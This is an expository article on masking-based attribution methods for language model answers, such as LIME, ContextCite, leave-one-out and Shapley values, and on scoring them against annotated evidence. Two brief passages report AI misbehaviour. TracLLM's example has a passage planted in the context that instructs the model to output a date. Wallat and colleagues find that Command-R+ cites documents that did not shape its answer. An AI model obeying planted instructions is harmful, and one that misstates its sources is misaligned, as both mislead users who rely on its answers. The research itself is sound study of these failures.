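# Masking-based attribution for language model answers, and scoring it against supporting evidence with IoU, F1 and AUROC

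## What masking explanations and supporting evidence are

A masking explanation estimates how much each part of a language model's input influenced the model's answer. To make one, a researcher hides some parts of the input, queries the model again, and records how much its support for the original answer drops. Repeating this enough times with different parts hidden gives every part a score. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internal workings.

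Such scores are hard to check, because nobody has an independent record of what the model used. Some question-answering datasets mark the sentences that support each correct answer, so researchers test a masking explanation by measuring how closely its high-scoring sentences match the marked ones. In *RoPE-LIME*, for example, Picov and Goru (2026) scored their method on 989 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, using the marked sentences as ground truth. The marks show which sentences support the correct answer, but it is less clear whether they show which sentences the model used.

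### An example with six sentences

Suppose a language model receives the question "In which country was the director of film X born?" together with these six invented sentences:

- s1: Marta Ruiz directed film X.
- s2: Film X reached cinemas in 1994.
- s3: The crew shot most of the film in Portugal.
- s4: Marta Ruiz was born in Lima, Peru.
- s5: Ruiz studied in Madrid.
- s6: Luis Ortega, who wrote the score for film X, was born in Chile.

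The correct answer is Peru. Finding it takes two steps, because s1 gives the director's name and s4 gives that person's birthplace. A question that requires combining information from several places is called a multi-hop question. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) provides about 113,000 question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia. Its questions require reasoning over more than one document, and the dataset marks the sentences needed for that reasoning. One of its questions, reproduced in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022), asks for the area of the desert that Ghanzi is in the middle of. One sentence places the town of Ghanzi in the Kalahari, and another gives the Kalahari's area as 900,000 km². The sentences that a dataset marks as needed for the answer are called gold evidence. In the film example, the gold evidence is s1 and s4.

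Each of the six sentences is a source, a unit of the input that receives a score. Sources are often sentences, but they can also be words, paragraphs or whole documents. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which sources are kept (1) and which are hidden (0), so the mask (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) hides only s4. Six sources allow 64 masks. A source's attribution score is the number a method assigns to its influence on the answer. Masking-based methods compute this score from how the model behaves under many masks.

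### From classifiers to generated answers

Much of this procedure goes back to LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for classifiers, which are models that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts flu from a patient's record, and LIME returns a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can then judge whether the prediction is based on sensible evidence.

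For a text classifier, LIME represents the input as a list of ones and zeros marking which words are present. It makes many altered copies by deleting words at random and runs the classifier on each copy to get the probability of the class being explained. It then fits a simple model, called the surrogate, to predict that probability from the ones and zeros alone. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The surrogate is usually linear and uses only a handful of words, so a person can read its weights as the explanation.

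Ribeiro and colleagues require the surrogate to be accurate only near the one input being explained, which they call local fidelity. They also name two ways it can fail. First, if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to that input, no linear surrogate will describe it well. Second, some behaviour cannot be explained by which parts of the input are present or absent. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tone of the whole picture, and deleting patches will not reveal this.

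The LIME paper describes a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism, which reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. This fits the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. An annotator asked to highlight the evidence for atheism in that post would never have chosen "Posting". A test of agreement with annotators would therefore have marked LIME down for this explanation, even though it correctly showed that the classifier relied on irrelevant words.

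Querying is harder when the model generates text instead of class labels. A classifier returns a probability for each class, which can be recorded directly. With s4 hidden, a language model might write "Peru", "She was born in Lima" or "The passage does not say", and the difference between two texts then has to be turned into a number. Picov and Goru add that repeating generation for every mask takes a lot of computation, and that a small change to the input can produce a very different text, which adds noise to the scores. The computation matters because the method depends on repeated queries. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies, but explaining one prediction by a large image network took them around ten minutes.

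*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) avoids regeneration by keeping the original answer and computing how probable the model makes it under each mask. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For s4, the method measures how far the probability of "Peru" falls when s4 is missing. What a method measures under each mask is called its target quantity. The same calculation works for a single statement inside a longer response, which is useful when a reader doubts one sentence of a three-paragraph answer. It requires token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models do not always provide.

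### Faithfulness and plausibility

The newsgroup explanation was informative about the classifier, but it would have been a poor argument about atheism. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In work that compares explanations with annotations, plausibility means agreement with what people regard as good reasons or evidence.

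Their paper is an opinion piece that relies mostly on constructed examples. In one, a system highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct outputs, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model reached those outputs. In another example, a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

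They draw two rules from this. First, tests of an explanation's faithfulness should not involve human judgement of its quality, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Second, the tests should not rely on human gold labels, because these carry assumptions about what the model ought to do, while an explanation method has to work on wrong outputs as well as right ones. If the second rule holds, s1 and s4 cannot be used as the gold labels in a faithfulness test, however carefully an annotator chose them.

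The rule may be too strict for some settings. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves reject all-or-nothing verdicts, arguing that any explanation simpler than the model must lose information, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness on particular tasks and inputs. Overlap with the annotated sentences may be a usable rough measure on tasks where models do depend on those sentences, but a researcher would first have to establish that dependence by some means other than the overlap score.

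Schuff and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate whether an explanation is faithful to a system from whether it convinces the user. If an explanation does both, and the system is then replaced with one that works differently, the user will find the same explanation just as convincing, but it will no longer be faithful. In the film example, a reader who sees s1 and s4 highlighted beside the answer "Peru" will be satisfied whichever model wrote the answer. Overlap with annotations may not track what readers value either. In a crowdsourcing study of question-answering systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard, Schuff and colleagues found that automatic scores of this type correlated poorly with people's ratings of explanation quality.

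### Contributive and corroborative attribution

Faithfulness and plausibility describe how good an explanation is, while the terms "corroborative" and "contributive" describe the kind of link it reports between text and answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second pair because two research communities were using "attribution" for unrelated things.

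Corroborative attribution finds sources that support a statement. Worledge and colleagues list three common tests: the source contains the statement word for word, the statement is a valid paraphrase of something in the source, or the statement follows logically from the source. None of these tests involves the model, so the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model produced it.

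Contributive attribution finds sources that caused the model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. In an appendix, they extend the idea to text in the prompt, comparing the model's output with what it would have produced without the source. Masking performs this second comparison. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explicitly adopt the contributive definition for their scores.

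Contributive and corroborative attribution can differ when the model misreads a sentence. Suppose the model answers "Chile" because it mistook the composer in s6 for the director, and it stops giving that answer once s6 is hidden. The contributive attribution is s6, but there is no corroborative attribution, since no sentence supports the statement that the director of film X was born in Chile. The gold evidence is still s1 and s4, because the dataset marks support for the correct answer, whatever the model answers. An accurate masking explanation would therefore name s6 and match none of the gold evidence, while one that named s1 and s4 would match all of it but be wrong about which sentence led to the model's answer.

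The opposite case arises when a model can already answer from its training. If the facts about Ruiz are stored in the model's weights, s4 still supports "Peru", but hiding it changes little or nothing. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) distinguishes depending on information from agreeing with it, and counts external information as influential only when the model gives the supported answer with the information present and rarely gives it without.

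Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested the effect directly in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They trained three open models further on cybersecurity documents, so that facts previously found only in the prompt were also in the weights. Then they compared how four attribution methods ranked the same passages before and after this training. Agreement between the two rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical order. Scores also shifted downwards for the three methods that score passages by the probability of the answer. Some of the change in ranking may come from other side effects of the extra training, which Trinh and colleagues leave to later work, but the downward shift would be expected if the models needed the supplied text less.

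Researchers disagree about how to interpret that result. Trinh and colleagues call the low scores unfaithful. They argue that a passage that supports a correct answer should keep its high score even when the model could answer without it, because a user who sees a low score cannot tell whether the passage is irrelevant or redundant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider a low score correct when the answer came from training, because the supplied text did not cause the answer. On the contributive definition, Cohen-Wang and colleagues seem to be right, and requiring supporting text always to score highly implicitly adds corroboration to that definition. Even so, a system that discards low-scoring passages may remove text that a person needs to verify the answer.

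Some researchers want an explanation to meet both standards. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) study the citations that a model writes into its own answers. They call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. To look for citations without that causal effect, they took short phrases from answers by Command-R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents, and pasted them into other documents. When they ran the model again, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) if that document was chosen at random, and in 57% if the model had earlier rated it relevant but not cited it. The experiment shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a document. Wallat and colleagues also infer that the model often answers first and looks for a source afterwards,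 which assumes that the added text did not change how the model reached its answer.

### What agreement could mean

Gold evidence is corroborative, in that it supports the correct answer, whereas a masking explanation is supposed to be contributive, showing what influenced the model's answer. The table shows four ways a model might answer the question about film X, assuming in each case that the masking explanation reports the influence perfectly.

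| How the model reaches its answer | Answer | Sources that influenced it | Gold evidence matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines s1 and s4 | Peru | s1, s4 | both sentences |
| Has the director's name from training, takes the birthplace from s4 | Peru | s4 | one of two |
| Has both facts from training | Peru | none | neither |
| Takes the composer in s6 for the director | Chile | s6 | neither |

The explanation is equally accurate in all four rows, but its agreement with the gold evidence ranges from complete to none. A method that never queries the model and picks the two sentences most useful for answering the question would choose s1 and s4 in every row. It would match the gold evidence completely each time, even where the model answered "Chile". How much agreement between a masking explanation and the gold evidence shows about the text the model used depends largely on how often real models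 behave as in the first row, and on whether anyone can find that out without relying on the annotations.

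## How masking turns an answer into scores for sentences

The table above assumes that masking measures influence perfectly. Actual methods estimate influence from a limited number of altered inputs. Their designers choose which masks to try, what replaces the hidden text, and how to reduce the results to one number per sentence. Two methods can therefore give the same sentence different scores, even for the same answer from the same model.

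### From context to scores

The procedure first splits the context, the text supplied with the question, into sources. The film example has six sources. The context averaged 42 sentences in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' sample of HotpotQA questions and 166 in TyDi QA, whose contexts are entire Wikipedia articles.

The next step is to choose the masks. Six sentences allow only 64 masks, so a researcher could try them all, but 42 sentences allow about 4.4 trillion, so methods have to draw a random sample. LIME's standard software for text first picks how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks that many words at random. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes this scheme and gives the default sample size as 5,000 altered texts.

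For each mask, the researcher rebuilds the input by joining the kept sentences in their original order and adding the question. HotpotQA's contexts consist of short titled documents, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep a document's title if any of its sentences is kept. A mask that hides every sentence in a document therefore hides its title too, so some of the title's influence may be counted in those sentences' scores.

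The model then reads the rebuilt input followed by the original answer, without writing anything new. The logarithms of the answer's token probabilities add up to its log-probability:

$$\log p(R \mid C_z, Q) = \sum_{t} \log p(r_t \mid C_z, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

Here R is the answer with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, Q is the question, and C_z is the context left after applying mask z. Suppose "Peru" has probability 0.9 with all six sentences present and 0.03 with s4 hidden. Its log-probability then falls from −0.11 to −3.51, a drop of 3.4.

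After n masks the researcher has n pairs, each with a mask and a value of the target quantity, and fits a surrogate to them. In LIME's standard text software, the surrogate minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(y_i - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2$$

Here d is the number of sources, yᵢ is the value measured for mask i, and z_ij is 1 if source j was present and 0 if it was hidden. The coefficient w_j is the attribution score of source j, and the intercept b is the surrogate's prediction for an empty context. The last term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that it has little effect with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of words and then fit coefficients for only those words.

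The weight πᵢ is where LIME's emphasis on nearby inputs enters. It depends on the cosine distance between the mask and a list of all ones, which works out to depend only on t, the fraction of the text removed:

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t}\,)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

At the default bandwidth, ν = 0.25, a mask that removes a quarter of the words has weight 0.87, one that removes half has 0.50, and one that removes three quarters has 0.14. A smaller ν makes the weights fall faster as more words are removed. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose ν, and the choice can reverse a conclusion. In one of their examples, the coefficient of "came" was negative when ν was about 0.1 and positive when it was above 0.2.

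### ContextCite's version

ContextCite applies the same procedure to language models. It samples masks uniformly, so each sentence independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, and it deletes the hidden sentences. It then converts the probability of the answer to a logit and fits with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). A linear surrogate can predict any number, but probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues prefer the logit, which has no limits. On the logit scale, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 counts as much as a fall from 0.1 to 0.01, about 2.4 units in each case. On the log-probability scale, the rise is only about 0.1 and the fall is about 2.3. The choice between these two scales matters mainly for short answers. A 40-token answer whose tokens average a probability of 0.8 has a total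 probability of about 0.0001, where the logit and the log-probability are almost identical.

With yᵢ as the logit of the answer's probability under mask i, the Lasso objective is:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(y_i - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

There are no distance weights. The penalty is on the absolute size of each coefficient, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01 throughout.

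In their main example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. They fitted the surrogate with only 32 masks. Ordinary least squares would have no unique solution, because 32 measurements cannot determine 98 coefficients and an intercept. Lasso handles this by favouring solutions in which few sentences have nonzero coefficients. Two sentences accounted for most of the response. The measured values fell into four clusters, according to which of the two were present, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

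Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify the small number of masks with a known result on sparse regression. If k of the d sentences in the context matter, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to k log d. Doubling the context from 98 to 196 sentences would then require about 15% more masks, provided k stays the same. To show that k is usually small, they removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. That count will miss any sentence whose content appears elsewhere in the context, since removing one copy changes little, so the number of sentences that support the answer may be larger than the count.

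ContextCite's scores are in logit units, so their size is meaningful. One HotpotQA question asks which artist worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011. The four highest scores for Llama-3-70B's answer were 7.96, 5.17, 4.88 and 2.93. According to the surrogate, including the top sentence multiplies the odds of the answer by roughly 2,900. For a TyDi QA question about the party of the Australian politician Robert Askin, the highest score for Llama-3-8B's answer was 0.039, which is a 4% change in the odds. One sentence still ranks first in that example, even though the surrogate found hardly any influence.

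Because ContextCite samples masks uniformly, it almost never measures the model on anything close to the full context, which the model had in view when it wrote its answer. With 42 sentences, the chance that a random mask hides four or fewer is about 3 in 100 million, while LIME's sampling would produce such masks about 10% of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore describe their surrogate as global, meaning that it approximates the model's behaviour over all subsets of the context. They report that a linear surrogate is often accurate in this sense, and suggest setting aside a few masks to check its accuracy for a given answer.

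### Removing one sentence, or adding sentences in every order

Leave-one-out needs no surrogate. The score of a source is the drop in the target quantity when that source alone is missing:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(\text{all sources}) - f(\text{all sources except } i)$$

Leave-one-out scoring takes d + 1 queries, one for the full input and one for each of the d sources, according to *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026). A context of 98 sentences therefore requires 99 queries, compared with 32 in ContextCite's example. *AttriBoT* (2024) and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) both look for ways to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once with less computation.

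An important sentence can still get a low leave-one-out score. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the release date of the second season of *Andor*. One passage in the context reports the date, and another is a planted instruction telling the model to output the same date. Removing either passage leaves the other, so the answer remains probable and both receive small scores.

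The reverse test is to give the model one text at a time and record the probability of the answer. This test fails on questions that need a combination of texts. If the context contains "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", neither sentence on its own makes "Alice is taller than Charlie" probable.

Shapley values are a compromise between the two tests. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players according to what each contributes. For text, imagine adding the sentences to an empty context one by one in a random order and noting how much the target quantity changes when sentence i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

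$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all d sources, S is any set of sources without i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An exact calculation needs the target quantity for all 2^d subsets, which takes 64 queries for the film example and 4.4 trillion for 42 sentences. In practice, researchers average over a sample of orders. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes a software library for attribution that offers this method as Shapley value sampling. Twenty random orders of 42 sentences take 822 queries, because each order has 41 intermediate contexts and all orders share the empty and full contexts.

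Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values by regression. It uses the same kind of linear surrogate as LIME, but a mask that keeps k of the d sources has the weight

$$\pi_{\text{SHAP}} = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

This weight is highest for masks that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing. At k = 0 and k = d, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the measured values there exactly. LIME, by contrast, gives almost no weight to nearly empty inputs.

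*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) proves that leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values except in degenerate cases. If two items play the same role in a prediction and either one is enough, each has a leave-one-out score of zero, but their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

### Two sentences and four masks

A context with only two sentences, A and B, is small enough to calculate every score by hand. Let the target quantity be 1 if the model fully supports its answer and 0 if it gives the answer no support. In one case, the answer requires both sentences, as in a two-step question with one fact in each. In the other, either sentence is enough because both contain the same fact.

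| Sentences kept | Answer needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out compares the first row with the rows that keep one sentence. When the answer needs both A and B, removing either one lowers the target quantity from 1 to 0, so each sentence scores 1. When either sentence is enough, removing one changes nothing, so each scores 0. Presenting each sentence alone gives scores of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With only two sentences, the Shapley value is the average of the scores from these two tests, so it is 0.5 for each sentence in both cases.

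An equally weighted linear fit over the four masks also gives A and B 0.5 each. A's coefficient is the average of the target quantity over the masks that keep A minus the average over the masks that hide it, and B's is calculated the same way. When the answer needs both sentences, this is (1 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5. When either sentence alone is enough, it is (1 + 1)/2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

The surrogate also fits equally well whether the answer needs both sentences or either one is enough. When the answer needs both, the surrogate is −0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B, where A and B are 1 if kept and 0 if hidden. It predicts 0.75 for the full context, 0.25 for each single sentence and −0.25 for the empty context. Every prediction misses by 0.25, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. The squared deviations of the measured values from their mean add up to 0.75, so the surrogate explains two thirds of the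 variance. When either sentence is enough, the intercept is +0.25, but every prediction still misses by 0.25 and the surrogate still explains two thirds of the variance. The two surrogates differ only in the intercept, which methods don't report as a score for any sentence.

Weighting the masks near the full input changes the scores. Let the full context have weight 1, each single-sentence context weight a, and the empty context weight b. Solving the weighted least-squares problem gives each sentence a score of

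$$\frac{a+b}{a+2b+ab} \ \text{ if the answer needs both,} \qquad \frac{b(1+a)}{a+2b+ab} \ \text{ if either is enough.}$$

Equal weights (a = b = 1) give a score of 0.5 in both cases. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the scores are 0.8 when the answer needs both parts and 0.2 when either is enough. LIME's default formula gives a = 0.50 and b = 0.0003 for a two-part text, so the scores are 0.999 and 0.001, almost the same as with leave-one-out.

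The cases are now easy to tell apart, but only because two sentences that each contain the answer have scores near zero. Those scores are acceptable if the reader wants to know which sentences were necessary for the answer, but misleading if the reader wants to know where the model could have found it.

The same weights have a smaller effect in a longer text because they depend on the fraction of the text that is missing. A mask that hides two sentences out of 42 has almost the same weight as one that hides a single sentence. For a long text at the default bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's closed formula for LIME's coefficients gives about 0.63 for each of two words that the prediction needs together and 0.37 for each of two interchangeable words, measured relative to an irrelevant word's score. With equal weights, both figures are 0.5.

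A surrogate with an added term for the pair, equal to 1 only when A and B are both present, would fit all four masks exactly. If the answer needs both sentences, the pair would have a coefficient of 1 and each single sentence 0. If either sentence is enough, each would have a coefficient of 1 and the pair −1. But a surrogate for 42 sentences would need 861 pair terms, and the result would no longer be one score per sentence.

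### What takes the place of the hidden text

All the calculations so far assume that hiding a sentence only removes its information. Deletion, the simplest option, can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a three-sentence example in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, which creates a false statement. In the film example, if s4 read "She was born in Lima", deleting s1 would make it unclear who "She" is, and s1's score would include part of the effect of losing s4's meaning.

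A researcher can instead put a placeholder in the gap, such as a row of dots or a neutral phrase. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* defines its leave-one-out method this way, replacing the hidden element with a baseline value. A placeholder keeps the remaining text in position and shows that something is missing, but the model may react to the placeholder itself, and the pronoun still lacks its antecedent.

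The third option is to have a language model write fluent replacement text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach for classifiers because deleting words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad", and a classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond unpredictably to such fragments. The method keeps the unmasked words unchanged and uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps, producing one new text per mask. Each explanation uses 20 of these texts. Claude is instructed to preserve the classifier's original label in half of them and to push the classifier towards a different label in the rest. The method then fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's predictions as usual.

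Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts, 50 from each of three tasks. A classifier using BERT, an earlier type of language model common in text classification, had labelled all of them correctly. They scored each explanation by its AUROC against words that people had marked as reasons for the label. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

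| Task | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2: positive or negative sentiment | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| HateXplain: hateful or offensive posts | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| CoLA: ungrammatical sentences | 0.255 | 0.598 |

The gains are 34%, 87% and 135%. Mihaila and colleagues conclude that building realistic altered texts is the main bottleneck for explanations of this kind, but the methods they compare differ in more than fluency. LIME-LLM masks words that already look important, so that the language model's fillers can change the label. It also relies on the language model to predict which fillers would do so, and a capable model can probably also predict which words people would mark. Some of the improvement could therefore come from these predictions rather than from a better account of the classifier. Agreement with human marks tests plausibility, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

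Fluent replacement also changes what a score measures. If the filler for "terrible" is "great", the score measures the effect of swapping the word for its opposite. If a filler for s4 read "Marta Ruiz was born in Quito, Ecuador", the probability of "Peru" would fall both because the original fact was gone and because the new sentence contradicted it. Mihaila and colleagues did not test generative models or long documents. For multi-hop questions, it is not known how large this effect is or how much computation it would take to write 20 or more new contexts per answer.

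### Positive and negative scores

A sentence's score is positive if including it makes the answer more probable, and negative if less probable. In the film example, s6 might have a negative score for "Peru" because it offers Chile as an alternative.

Methods can rank sentences by signed score or by absolute score, and the two rankings may place different amounts of the gold evidence at the top. Suppose the scores are 3.0 for s4, 2.1 for s1, −2.5 for s6 and close to zero for the rest. By signed score, the top two sentences are s4 and s1, which make up the gold evidence. By absolute score, they are s4 and s6, so s1 is missed. Both rankings are faithful to the same surrogate, but the absolute ranking also places sentences high if they pushed the model strongly away from its answer.

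Ribeiro and colleagues used both conventions in one paper. They highlighted only the positively weighted patches when explaining image predictions. When choosing a representative set of explanations to show a user, they measured a word's importance by the absolute value of its coefficient.

Signs may also explain the odd values in LIME-LLM's comparison. Noisy scores should give a ROC-AUC near 0.5, but LIME's were 0.336 on HateXplain and 0.255 on CoLA, so the words that people had marked tended to rank below the others. Reversing the order of all scores turns a ROC-AUC of x into 1 − x, which would raise LIME to 0.664 and 0.745, higher than LIME-LLM on both tasks. This pattern would appear if the LIME scores described one fixed class instead of the class the classifier had predicted. On CoLA, where every test sentence was ungrammatical, scores for the class "acceptable" would be reversed. On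 SST-2, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, half would be reversed and the average would be near 0.5, as it was. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to broken text, and that may be right. Without the individual scores, the fixed-class explanation remains a guess, but it would be worth ruling out before attributing the whole difference to fluent text.

### Variation between samples of masks

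Because the masks are random, running a method twice can give different scores for the same answer. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that LIME is fairly robust to this noise because distant samples have little weight. Later researchers were less confident, and Mihaila and colleagues list half a dozen methods designed to make LIME's explanations more stable.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that with enough samples, LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and the settings. The number of samples that guarantees this in their theorem grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor of e^(10/ν²). At the default bandwidth ν, that factor is e^160, a number with 70 digits. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer samples were enough in their experiments. When they ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct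 words, using 5,000 samples per run, the coefficients clustered around the theoretical values.

The classifier in that experiment was a rule that returned 1 if the review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". LIME gave high scores to these three words and near-zero scores to the others. Leave-one-out would have given all three a score of zero, because the review met both conditions and deleting any one word would not have changed the output.

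Scores from 32 masks on a language model are noisier than scores from 5,000 masks on a simple rule. Each sentence is present in about 16 of the 32 masks and absent from the rest. Suppose one important sentence shifts the logit by 8 units, about the size of the top score in the King Crimson example. By chance, it will usually appear slightly more often with some irrelevant sentences than with others. Comparing average logits with and without an irrelevant sentence would typically give that sentence a false score of about 1.4, positive or negative, from this imbalance alone. Regression corrects much of this error by estimating the effects of all the sentences together, and Lasso pushes small remaining errors to zero. These corrections are less reliable for middling scores, which often decide whether the second or third gold sentence ranks above the distractors.

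Averages over a dataset can hide this variation. In the LIME-LLM comparison, the 95% confidence interval for LIME's mean ROC-AUC across 30 random seeds was no wider than ±0.003, but scores for individual words can be unstable even when the mean over 50 texts is stable. Explaining the same answer several times with fresh masks shows directly how often the top sentences change. Using more masks reduces the sampling noise, but the scores still settle around values that depend on the bandwidth and replacement text.

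### When earlier text already contains the answer

Each token a language model generates depends on what it has already written, so a method that scores one statement in a response needs a rule for handling the statements before it. ContextCite leaves them in place, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues show how this can hide the influence of the context. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", using a context that mentions the birth year. ContextCite attributes the first statement to the sentence with the birth year, but it may find no attribution for the second, because the model can infer the age from its own previous statement even when the context is empty.

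The same difficulty is larger for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning contains "Marta Ruiz was born in Lima, so the country is Peru", the final answer will remain probable whatever happens to s4. Splitting the log-probability into two parts shows where the influence has gone:

$$\log p(\text{reasoning, answer} \mid C) = \log p(\text{reasoning} \mid C) + \log p(\text{answer} \mid C, \text{reasoning})$$

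Suppose that hiding s4 lowers the first part by 5.0 and the second by 0.1. A method that scores only the final answer, with the reasoning held fixed, gives s4 a score of only 0.1, even though the model took the birthplace from s4 while reasoning.

Scoring the reasoning and the answer together would recover the 5.0, but it would also credit sentences that influence only the reasoning. If the reasoning remarks that the crew filmed in Portugal and that this is irrelevant, s3 will score high because it makes that remark probable, although it played no part in choosing "Peru". Generating new reasoning under every mask and counting how often the answer is still "Peru" would measure the effect on the answer itself, but 20 attempts for each of 32 masks would take 640 full generations for one question.

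Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, propose attributing the final response to sentences in the reasoning, which they call thought attribution. A researcher could then attribute the most influential of those sentences to the context in a second step. For the film question, the first step might attribute "Peru" to the sentence about Lima, and the second might attribute that sentence to s4. But the two sets of scores are hard to combine into one number for s4, because each step holds a different piece of text fixed.

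## Explaining closed models and long contexts

The calculations so far need the probability of a fixed answer under every mask, but companies that sell access to a closed model may return the text of an answer without its token probabilities. Every mask also requires another model call, which adds up to a lot of computation when the context is a 6,000-word contract. Researchers get around the missing probabilities by comparing texts or querying a different model, and they reduce the computation by masking less of the text, but these workarounds can change what a score measures.

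### Comparing answers as text

A researcher with text-only access to a model can generate a new answer for each mask and measure how much it differs from the original. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) does this for the words of short prompts such as "What is the meaning of life?"

Their method, gSMILE, removes or replaces words in the prompt, collects the model's answer to each altered prompt, and computes the Word Mover's Distance between that answer and the original. This distance relies on embeddings, which represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. It is the smallest total movement that turns the words of one text into the words of the other, so identical answers have a distance of zero. gSMILE then fits a linear surrogate that predicts the distance from the mask. The weight of altered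 prompt i in this fit is

$$\pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

where δᵢ is the Word Mover's Distance between the original and altered prompts, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. If 1 marks a kept word, an influential word gets a negative coefficient, because keeping it keeps the distance small.

Before fitting the surrogate, gSMILE filters the altered prompts. It pools the embeddings of the original and new answers, draws two random groups from the pool 100,000 times, and counts how often they lie further apart than the two real answers. If this happens often, the method discards the altered prompt. The filter removes differences that could be chance, but it may also remove useful data, because an unchanged answer is evidence that the missing words did not matter.

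Unlike a change in log-probability, a text distance also doesn't show whether hiding part of the context made the original answer more or less likely. In the film example, suppose the full context produces "Peru, although the composer was born in Chile", and hiding s6 produces "Peru". The text changes a lot, so s6 looks influential even though the model names the same country. Short factual answers cause another problem because "Peru" and "Chile", both South American countries, probably lie close together in the embedding space. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one could therefore produce a smaller distance than replacing "Peru" with a full sentence that means the same thing.

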